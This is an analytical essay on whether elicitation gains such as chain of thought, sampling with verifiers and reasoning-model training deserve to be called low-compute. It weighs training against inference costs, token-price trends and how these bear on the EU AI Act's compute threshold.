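Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. Outsiders don't know which base models the companies used. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1, for example, in which case comparing o3 with GPT-4o counts some of the gain from better pre-training as a gain from reasoning. The S-curve biases the estimates in the opposite direction. Newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so scores rise faster along the curve than they would have from compute alone, and a steeper curve gives a smaller CEG.

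The gain was also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Ho and Berg suggest that fiction is harder to evaluate and train on than mathematics, and that the models' ability to interpret images may limit their guesses about photographs.

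### Comparing answers of the same length

The even split overstates training's share of the gain. Ho and Berg noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with extended thinking off. Some of the gain they attributed to training therefore came from longer answers. In October 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used the same data to correct for this.

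On the hardest level of MATH, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Extend the line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. At this length, the line is 6 points above the older model's score. Ord credits these points to reinforcement learning.
3. Follow the line forward to answers about 30 times as long. The score rises by another 28 points, which he credits to inference.

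The total gain is 34 points, and longer answers supply 28/34, or 82 per cent. He repeated the calculation on two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The second step relies on extrapolation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet never wrote answers as short as its predecessor's. Its score rose 28 points as its answers grew 30-fold, or about 5.7 points per doubling. If its shortest answers were twice as long as the older model's, it scored about 12 points higher with them, and correcting for length removes about half of that lead. If halving their length would not have lowered the score at all, training would account for 12 points of the gain and longer answers for 22, or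 65 per cent. If the shortest answers were three times as long, the same assumption leaves 56 per cent for longer answers. The exact share on MATH is therefore uncertain, but longer answers still account for most of the gain.

The straight line also doesn't account for scores being limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. It treats a move from 2 to 6 per cent as equal to one from 52 to 56, although the first triples the number of problems solved and the second hardly changes it. Measuring gains in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, allows for this. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 8 per cent on Mock AIME, Ord's two gains would take the score to 12 and then 57 per cent, and the share from longer answers would be 83 per cent instead of 92. From a starting score of 2 per cent, it would be 71. Ord acknowledges that the straight line exaggerates the Mock AIME result, and reports that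 the gain from training stays well below the gain from length with any S-curve.

### Would longer answers help without the training?

Ord's method adds the effect of training first and the effect of longer answers second. This order matters if training is what makes longer answers useful. A complete comparison needs scores for the untrained and trained models at both lengths, but the data contain only three of these four scores. Nobody measured how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained on MATH from 30 times as many tokens. The table shows how much the value of training depends on this missing number.

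| Gain of the untrained model from 30 times the tokens | Value of training at the short length | Value of training at the long length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6 points | 34 points |
| 10 points | 6 points | 24 points |
| 28 points | 6 points | 6 points |

In the first row, longer answers add nothing without training, so one could credit training with all 34 points. In the last row, the two changes work independently, so Ord's split is correct whichever change is made first.

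The true value probably lies in between. We can't expect an ordinary model to benefit from writing a chain of thought 30 times as long, but it could use the same compute to sample 30 answers and take a vote. Voting over 40 sampled answers raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 18 points, although GSM8K is much easier than the hardest problems in MATH.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord describes reinforcement learning as having unlocked the ability to use longer chains of thought. His percentages are therefore a poor measure of what caused the improvement. They are best read as a measure of what a user would lose by limiting the reasoning model to its predecessor's answer length, which is what matters for the cost of use. By his rough figures, the early reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much compute to train as their base models, but about 30 times as much to run when achieving their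 best scores. DeepSeek-R1's training multiplier would be 1.2, which hardly changes the comparison.

### More reinforcement learning or more tokens

A developer can also improve a reasoning model by training it for longer. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted the model's AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute and, separately, against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord inferred from the spacing that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference compute and from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning.

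The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord concludes that matching 100 times the inference takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. The rounded scores give a factor of about 4,000, because the gain to match is 60 points and each hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 33. A later chart for o3 fits Ord's figure better, with a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude.

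Despite that poor rate, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it was a tiny part of training. Increasing it tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent of pre-training compute, raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent. By Ord's estimate, this improves performance as much as writing three times as many tokens, so a one-time increase in training compute lets the model reach its old score with a third of the tokens at every use. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times pre-training compute. Ord expected that developers could scale reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute for only about one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. After that, longer answers would be the main way to turn compute into better performance.

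Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning opens up harder tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs well. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because Ord read slopes off a few points on charts without numbers, and training methods have probably improved since o3. In one study of training methods, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would make reinforcement learning about as effective as inference, so a hundredfold increase in either would bring about the same gain. The study shows how sensitive Ord's figure is to the algorithm, but it used much less compute than o1 or o3,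 so it doesn't provide a replacement figure.

### Do the extra inference costs last?

The same reply disputes that long answers will stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

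This decline has several causes. Developers train models to reason more concisely, and they train smaller, cheaper models on some of the long reasoning that larger models produce. Better software and chips also reduce the cost of each token. According to the reply, small models may eventually be too small for difficult tasks, and models trained on another model's output tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

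Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), arguing that costs should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task. If a model spends $5 on a task worth $100 of human work and its successor spends $50 on one worth $1,000, the cost has risen tenfold but is still one-twentieth of the human cost. Redwood uses "inference scaling" to mean a gain that comes from raising the model's cost as a share of the human cost.

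Ord replied in a comment on the post that the data for short and medium tasks look even better than Redwood had suggested. For some models, the length of the tasks they could complete seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute, so doubling the compute would allow a task 32 times as long. He agreed that this would strengthen the case for treating this range separately from the later one, where more compute helps much less. Later that month, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted a small slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He added that METR's measurements of task length might keep rising in the meantime because they are not very sensitive to cost.

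### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

Price data support both Epoch AI's claim about fixed capabilities and Ord's concern about new ones. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens used by the lowest available token prices. Among models that offered the best score for their price, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on Mock AIME between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate for a set of software repairs was 4.7 a year, but the data were too sparse to rule out an increase in cost.

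Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, setting a new record costs ten times as much as before.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how quickly scores would have improved at a fixed cost. Among the models with the best value for money, progress on GPQA Diamond was 1.30 log-odds a year, but 0.68 after controlling for cost, so higher spending accounts for about half of the progress. On Mock AIME, controlling for cost reduced progress by only 15 per cent, from 2.6 to 2.2.

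That is the reverse of Ord's ranking, in which Mock AIME depended most on longer answers. Ord counted tokens for one pair of models, while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars for many models over 19 months, during which tokens became cheaper. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved AIME scores without directly raising inference costs. But their result is a correlation, and controlling for cost made no difference in the much smaller sample of seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond.

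Estimates of how fast prices fall differ by more than a factor of 100. The last column of the table shows how long each rate, if it continued, would take to offset a 30-fold increase in cost.

| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Factor per year | Time to offset 30× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token, at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 | 0.5 to 1.5 years |
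| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question, at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 | 1.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 | 1.5 to 2.1 years |
| The same, from better algorithms alone | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 3 | 3.1 years |
| Zhu | A token, at fixed general capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 | 6.7 years |

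Prices per token are the weakest evidence on reasoning models, because a model with cheap tokens can still cost more per question if it writes many of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the highest rates of price decline reflect not only more efficient algorithms but also cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training to make inference cheaper. Such training shifts part of the cost from each use back to the developer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated their figure of about 3 using only open-weight models, which many companies can compete to offer, and then removing the effect of hardware improvements.

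The 13-fold estimate, Epoch AI's latest, comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens each model used. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a summary by the Portuguese technology site Pplware, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at one level of accuracy fell from $0.30 with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in less than 18 months. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the average.

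Costs fell fastest for newly reached scores, by 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter two years later, or factors of about 75 and 5 a year. According to Pplware, the researchers suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins, and the compute behind each answer fell more slowly than its price. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for such benchmarks, and that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

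In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline across the wider market. He combined scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how list prices changed for models at the same point on it. The price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent), but didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The prices of existing models fell by only 7 per cent a year.

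Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year, or 2.3 with a higher threshold, so averaging over expensive models doesn't fully explain Zhu's slower rate. But his figures don't rule out the 13-fold estimate, because they cover a different period and leave out changes in the number of tokens per task.

An index of the price per completed task would be the most useful evidence here, and Zhu tried to build one. He reported a result in the first version of his paper, from August 2026, but withdrew it in the revised version. Depending on the method, the log price per task rose by 0.31 or 0.79 a year or fell by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that he had to apply token counts from a single measurement, in July or August 2026, to all the earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87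 models that were the cheapest at some level in Emberson and Roodman's data.

Falling token prices don't necessarily remove the inference multiplier. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an answer 30 times as long as another still costs 30 times as much. The multiplier shrinks only if models reach the same score with fewer tokens, as they did on FrontierMath. A user with a fixed task therefore benefits from both cheaper tokens and shorter answers, but users who always want the best available score have faced rising bills.

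## Is it misleading to call these gains low-compute?

An elicitation gain can be low-compute in three senses. It can take little compute to discover and install, little compute per answer, or little compute in total over all the answers a model gives. A prompt that asks for reasoning takes no training compute but lengthens every answer. Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator takes some training compute but leaves its answers about as long as before. A technique that multiplies the compute per answer by 200 still uses little in total for someone who wants ten answers.

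The evidence is strongest for the first sense, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues write of "low compute costs" when they discuss who could develop an enhancement, but they warn in the same paper that inference costs matter more in large-scale deployment. The label becomes misleading when people use it without distinguishing development from deployment. Even for development, the figures are minimums, because they include the successful fine-tuning run but not the failed experiments before it.

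### When the saved training runs out

Over a model's lifetime,

total compute = training compute + number of uses × compute per use

Suppose a small model with an elicitation technique performs as well as a larger plain model. Let T be each model's training compute, including any fine-tuning, and c its compute per answer, including the technique. The two totals are equal when the number of uses is

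n = (T_large − T_small) / (c_small − c_large)

The small model takes less total compute below n uses, and the larger model takes less above n. If the small model's answers take no more compute than the larger model's, there is no break-even point and the small model always takes less total compute.

If both models trained on the same D tokens and a plain answer takes t tokens, the formula becomes

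n = (3D / t) × (M − 1) / (m − M)

where M is the ratio of the models' parameters and m is the technique's inference multiplier. The small model's answers are more expensive only if m is greater than M.

Developers who train efficiently increase parameters and text together, so a model with nine times the training compute has only about three times the parameters. An elicited model therefore uses less compute per answer than the larger plain model it matches only if its inference multiplier is below the square root of its CEG. The limit is 3 for a CEG of 9 and 10 for a CEG of 100. Techniques that rely on ordinary fine-tuning stay well below this limit, but many that rely on search or sampling do not.

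### Chain of thought on PaLM

Chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K by more than scaling the model to 540 billion parameters would have, and the smaller model took about a ninth as much compute to train. But if the reasoning makes its answers ten times longer, each one takes about 1.15 times as much compute as a direct answer from the larger model (62 × 10 = 620 units, compared with 540).

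The smaller model saves about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. If a plain answer has 10 tokens, each of the smaller model's reasoned answers takes 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP more than a plain answer from the larger model, which uses up the saving after about 1.4 trillion answers. A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day, an example from Villalobos and Atkinson, would take about 13 years to give that many answers.

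This calculation leaves out the question, which the model also has to process. Including a 50-token question lowers the multiplier from 10 to 2.5. The larger model then uses about 3.5 times as much compute per answer as the smaller one, so there is no break-even point.

The result depends even more on how well the larger model was trained. If a better-trained baseline lowers the CEG to about 2.4, a plain model with about 70 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens would match the smaller PaLM with reasoning. It would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP more to train than the smaller PaLM, but less than half as much compute per answer. Counting the compute used to process each question, the savings would equal the extra training compute after about 40 billion answers, which the same service would reach in four and a half months.

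### A hundred samples and a verifier

The second case uses Cobbe and colleagues' verifier for GSM8K. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters writes 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, and a verifier of the same size reads all of them:

- small model with verifier: 2 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 200 tokens × 200 passes ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer
- 175-billion-parameter model answering once: 2 × 175 × 10⁹ × 200 tokens ≈ 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per answer

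The small model needs about 3 × 10²³ fewer FLOP to train but about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ more for each answer. The extra inference compute cancels the training saving after roughly 650 million answers, or just over two days at 300 million answers a day.

The calculation assumes that both models trained on 300 billion tokens, that their solutions are equally long, and that reading a solution takes as much compute as writing it. It leaves out the compute for reading the questions and the negligible compute for fine-tuning the verifier. It also assumes that someone has to train one of the two models. For a person who can already use both, there is no training compute to save, so the small model uses more compute from the first answer.

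The break-even point is sensitive to the number of samples:

| Solutions written and scored | FLOP per answer | Answers before the saved training is used up |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | no limit |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 billion |
| 50 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 billion |
| 100 | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 650 million |
| 400 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 150 million |

The first three rows apply only if the small model still matches the large one with fewer than the 100 samples used in Cobbe and colleagues' headline comparison. The break-even number of answers is inversely proportional to solution length, so at 2,000 tokens per solution it would be 65 million.

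### One user's bill and a company's

For a single user, there is a strong case for calling these gains low-compute. Running the verifier on 1,000 problems uses an extra 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/650,000 of the training compute saved. At the 2024 price Erdil quotes for a model of similar size, the 40,000 tokens for one problem would cost less than a cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $30 million to $90 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Many people and small organizations can therefore afford to use a technique that needs a lot of inference compute on a modest number of problems, though they could not pay for the equivalent training.

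The gap widens as models grow. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the FLOP needed to process one token is about the square root of the FLOP used to train the model. A model trained with 10²² FLOP would therefore have to process about 10¹¹ tokens to match its training compute, and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 10¹³. Individual models vary a lot around this rule, but it implies that one person's use is a shrinking share of the total.

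The case against the label rests on the total compute used across all users. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example, each of the 300 million daily questions takes 1,000 tokens, for about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size efficiently takes about 3.5 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing one in use. Answering a year of questions therefore takes about ten times as much compute as training the model. A technique that doubled the tokens per question would add the compute of another ten training runs every year.

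Villalobos and Atkinson cite a finding that inference accounted for 60 per cent of Google's machine-learning compute in sampled weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021, before chatbots became popular.

A high multiplier also restricts who can use a technique. Chips that can normally answer 300 million questions a day could answer only 1.5 million if each answer took 200 times as much compute. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023 that companies would run their public models with little inference compute and keep more capable, high-inference versions for themselves or a few customers. Reasoning models have since brought long answers to ordinary users, so the divide is less sharp than they predicted. But a company can still publish a score from a setting that most of its customers can't afford, and readers can't tell if the company doesn't report the cost.

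### How a developer would divide the compute

A company that expects heavy use can reduce its inference compute by training more. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out how much. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. At an exchange rate of 1, training with ten times the compute would let it reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute, so the total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

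More generally, at an exchange rate of r, multiplying training compute T by 10ˣ lets the developer divide total inference compute I by 10^(rx), which gives

total = T × 10ˣ + I × 10^(−rx)

If T and I are already the best choice, a very small change in x leaves the total the same. Setting the derivative at x = 0 to zero gives

T = r × I

The developer should divide compute equally between training and inference if the exchange rate is 1, but put two-thirds into training if it is 2. For example, if 300 zettaFLOP were divided equally at a rate of 2, increasing training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference compute by 0.2 would reduce the total to about 283 zettaFLOP without changing performance.

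Epoch AI concludes that spending on training and inference should usually be similar, because the best split would be more lopsided than ten to one only if r were below 0.1 or above 10. The argument requires the trade-off to hold only near the developer's current choice. But a company may already have used up the known ways of saving inference compute, and it can't predict demand exactly. Compute bought later may also be cheaper, which favours spending on inference.

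This result implies that a technique that needs no training can still be a reason to use more training compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 zettaFLOP for training and 100 for inference, then adopts a prompt that makes every answer take ten times as much compute. The total rises from 200 to 1,100. If the exchange rate is still 1, the developer could get the same improved performance by using about 316 for each, for a total of 632. Although the prompt itself took no training compute, offering its benefit at scale with the least total compute means roughly tripling the training compute.

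Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, make a similar calculation for the size of a model. Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained using their scaling law, and developers often take the law to recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter. That recommendation minimizes training compute alone. Sardana and colleagues instead hold the model's loss fixed and minimize

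6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × inference tokens

where N is the number of parameters. This has no exact algebraic solution, so they solve it numerically. Their results show how the best choice depends on use:

| Quality wanted | Expected inference tokens | Cheapest choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of a 7B Chinchilla-style model | 100 billion | 6B model, 1.18 times the text | not given |
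| That of a 13B model | 2 trillion | 7B model, more text | 17% |
| That of a 30B model | 10 trillion | 13.6B model, 2.84 times the text | 28% |

The usual recommendation is nearly optimal when there are far fewer inference tokens than training tokens, but it differs substantially from the optimum at about a billion requests. An elicitation technique that makes answers ten times longer also multiplies the inference tokens by ten, so a developer who expects to use one should train a smaller model for longer than these figures suggest.

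Sardana and colleagues tested whether such long training works by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, and they saw no sign of a minimum useful model size. But the loss fell more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. The savings they estimated using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants may therefore be too optimistic for models that are used very heavily.

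*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* includes repeated sampling in the compute calculation. It compares models given the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same inference budget, which is enough for about 27 samples from a model with 37 million parameters but only two from one with 455 million. On LAMBADA, the small model solved 49.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 27.3 per cent for the larger one, which was the best of the models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters. Small, long-trained models scored highest on all eight tasks, though every model tested had fewer than a billion parameters. The score was also pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so the advantage should be smaller where the system has to choose an answer without a reliable check.

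### Training the gain into the model

Distillation moves a technique's compute from inference to training more directly. A developer runs a compute-intensive system, collects its outputs, and fine-tunes a model to produce similar results with less compute. Epoch AI groups distillation with training smaller models for longer, since both use more training compute to reduce inference compute. Chain of thought and repeated sampling do the opposite. Extra training is done once and benefits every copy of the model, so it saves more compute as use grows.

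The teacher can be the model itself. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model generated chains of reasoning, kept those whose answers won a majority vote, and was trained on them. Its scores improved both with and without chain-of-thought prompting, so training had built some of the benefit of voting into the model.

Whether a student model's answers take less compute to generate depends on what it learns to imitate. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a student trained on a teacher's full reasoning scored 37.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, with an average of 8,740 tokens per answer. A student trained only on the teacher's final answers scored between 32 and 34 per cent, with about 320 to 540 tokens. Training on only the final answers therefore shortened the output by a factor of at least 16 and lowered the score by about four to five points.

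The student trained on full reasoning had also lost the ability to be brief, and still wrote 5,134 tokens on average when told not to think. A student trained on a mixture, with full reasoning in 40 per cent of the examples, wrote 9,155 tokens when asked to think and 847 when asked not to, so its users could choose when to get the longer answer.

*System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to fine-tuning on written chains of thought, while generating 91 per cent fewer tokens and running more than 20 times faster. Its method first trains a model to reason in its internal numerical states instead of in words, then trains small added modules that let unimportant steps skip some of the model's layers. A 91 per cent reduction in tokens would almost exactly cancel a tenfold increase in length. However, the reduction was measured against models fine-tuned for reasoning, and it doesn't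 establish that the method would preserve the abilities of a large general reasoning model.

Distillation, too, saves compute overall only if the model answers enough questions. Fine-tuning Orca on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If fine-tuning of that size let a 13-billion-parameter model write 8,400 fewer tokens per answer, the savings would match the fine-tuning compute after about 10 million answers, not counting the compute the teacher models used to write the examples. A large company would reach that number within hours, while a researcher with a few thousand questions would use less compute by skipping the fine-tuning and generating the long answers.

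The recurring inference compute can often be avoided, which is a good argument for calling these gains low-compute. But removing it takes new training and may also lose part of the gain. When Gai and colleagues trained models to reproduce a scaffold's work, the performance of student models the same size as the original levelled off below that of the scaffolded system.

### How much of the gain belongs to the idea

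A new method that uses more compute than an old one may score higher only because of the compute. Giving the old method the same budget separates the two:

- due to compute: old method at the new budget − old method at the old budget
- due to the idea: new method at the new budget − old method at the new budget

In Wang, Wei and colleagues' test of LaMDA on GSM8K, a vote over 40 answers from reordered prompts scored 2.1 points higher than a single answer. Sampling varied reasoning added another 8.5 points, for a total gain of 10.6.

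The split depends on which old method is chosen, so a fair test has to use the strongest simple one. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) used majority voting over chains of thought as the simple method and compared it with more elaborate strategies on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Each strategy could use up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used 20 samples, a three-round debate among six copies of the model used 18 queries, and Reflexion used 19 queries for ten attempts and nine reflections.

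Majority voting usually matched or beat both strategies at the same budget on five benchmarks of mathematics, commonsense and multi-step questions. It also beat most of the other prompting strategies in the study. One exception was HotpotQA, where combining voting with a prompt to plan before solving beat voting alone. Wang, Jain and colleagues propose counting a strategy as effective only if it beats a baseline with an equal budget, and most of these strategies did not meet that standard.

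The debate results suggest why. In the first round, the six copies answer independently, which is the same as sampling six answers for a vote. In later rounds, they read one another's answers, and the answers become less varied. Unlike with independent samples, a shared mistake can then spread, and each round takes more compute as the transcript grows.

In one setting, GPT-4 on the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts beat simpler strategies by a wide margin when all had the same large budget, because the simpler strategies had stopped improving early at a low score. With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did considerably worse than majority voting. A method's advantage at an equal budget can therefore depend on the model.

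The answer can also depend on the budget. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that simple reasoning strategies reached a ceiling as their budgets grew and that more sophisticated ones could pass it, although it tested only a few models and datasets. Once the old method has levelled off, extra compute helps little without the new idea. A comparison at one small budget would not show this, so researchers should compare performance across a range of budgets.

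An "equal budget" comparison also has to specify the unit. Wang, Jain and colleagues prefer tokens to queries, because one debate query can be much longer than one sampled answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) holds FLOP equal when it compares majority voting with verifiers that write out their checks. It leaves comparisons at equal waiting time on particular chips to future work.

### Was chain of thought an idea alone?

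Chain-of-thought prompting uses more compute per answer. Because it needs no training and only a few written examples, people sometimes present it as a large gain from an idea alone. Testing that claim requires estimating how much of the gain the same extra compute could have produced if used in other ways.

Besides their test with dots, Wei and colleagues provide other evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. In one test, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the question into an equation is difficult. When they gave LaMDA worked examples with much terser reasoning, it still beat the baseline by a large margin, so the gain didn't require long explanations.

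Reasoning can also be compared with a larger model that uses the same inference compute. In the PaLM example with a 50-token question, reasoning multiplied the compute per answer by 2.5. The same compute could run a model with about 155 billion parameters without reasoning. But the reasoning prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters would have, so for these problems and models, most of the gain comes from the method rather than the added compute.

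That conclusion doesn't extend to every task. On the newer models in Lanham and colleagues' study, most of the CEGs for reasoning were between 1.2 and 2. In an efficiently trained family, a CEG of 2 corresponds to a model with about 1.4 times the parameters. If reasoning again multiplied inference compute by 2.5, a larger model without reasoning would reach the same score with less inference compute, though it would need more training compute. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens per answer, and this extra length accounts for most of their gain over predecessors that write answers of ordinary length.

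An important comparison is missing even for PaLM. Wei and colleagues' baseline was a single direct answer. A fair baseline would use the same compute to sample several direct answers and then take a vote. With a multiplier of 2.5, that would allow only two or three answers, and voting over so few seldom helps much. This comparison therefore probably wouldn't overturn the result for short chains, but it could matter a great deal for long ones.

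### What to report with a gain

"Low-compute" is a fair description of installing most of these techniques and a poor one of using many of them at scale. "Low training compute" would be more accurate. A better remedy is to report the CEG together with the one-time cost, the inference multiplier and the number of uses, because any one of these can make the same technique look cheap or expensive. For the two cases above, the report would look like this:

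| | Chain of thought, PaLM 62B | 100 samples and a verifier, GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| CEG on GSM8K | about 9, or 2.4 against a better-trained baseline | over 26 |
| One-time compute, as a share of pre-training | none | 0.05% |
| Inference multiplier | 2.5 with the question included, 10 for the answer alone | 200 |
| Compute per answer, relative to the larger plain model | 0.3×, or 1.15× for the answer alone | 7.7× |
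| Uses before the saved training is used up | no limit, or 1.4 trillion for the answer alone | 650 million |
| Simple method tested at the same inference budget | none | none |

The number of uses should include the developer's estimate of demand, since one company produces 650 million answers in two days, while a laboratory will never need that many. The last row matters when someone wants to credit the gain to the technique itself. Filling it in requires running majority voting with the same compute, but no new training.

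## What do the measurements mean for compute thresholds and safety testing?

Some laws put stricter rules on AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Lawmakers chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and few companies can afford enough to reach the limit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

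Elicitation gains make training compute a less accurate proxy for capability. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but better prompts, tools and longer answers can keep improving what the model can do. Light further training adds little to the compute total. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 implies about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning together, about a third of the European Union's threshold.

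### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, usually the companies that develop them and put them on the European market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The law can therefore cover a strong model trained with relatively little compute, but only once someone has noticed it.

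These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 delayed other obligations but not these (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

Some critics also think the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon pass the limit, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Raising the limit would address this criticism, but it would also exempt more of the models that elicitation can improve, a problem that calls for a lower limit.

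The way the Commission counts compute determines which elicitation gains the threshold can register:

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Running the model after release |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing model whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model that serves only as a teacher |
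| | Training reward models, running evaluations and failed experiments |

Prompting, voting and scaffolds therefore add nothing to the count. A verifier probably adds nothing either, since it resembles a reward model. The count also leaves out the teacher's training in distillation, so none of the compute used to train GPT-4 would count towards Orca's total, even though Orca was trained on GPT-4's answers.

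### When someone modifies a model

The European Commission says a company that fine-tunes another company's model should become the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

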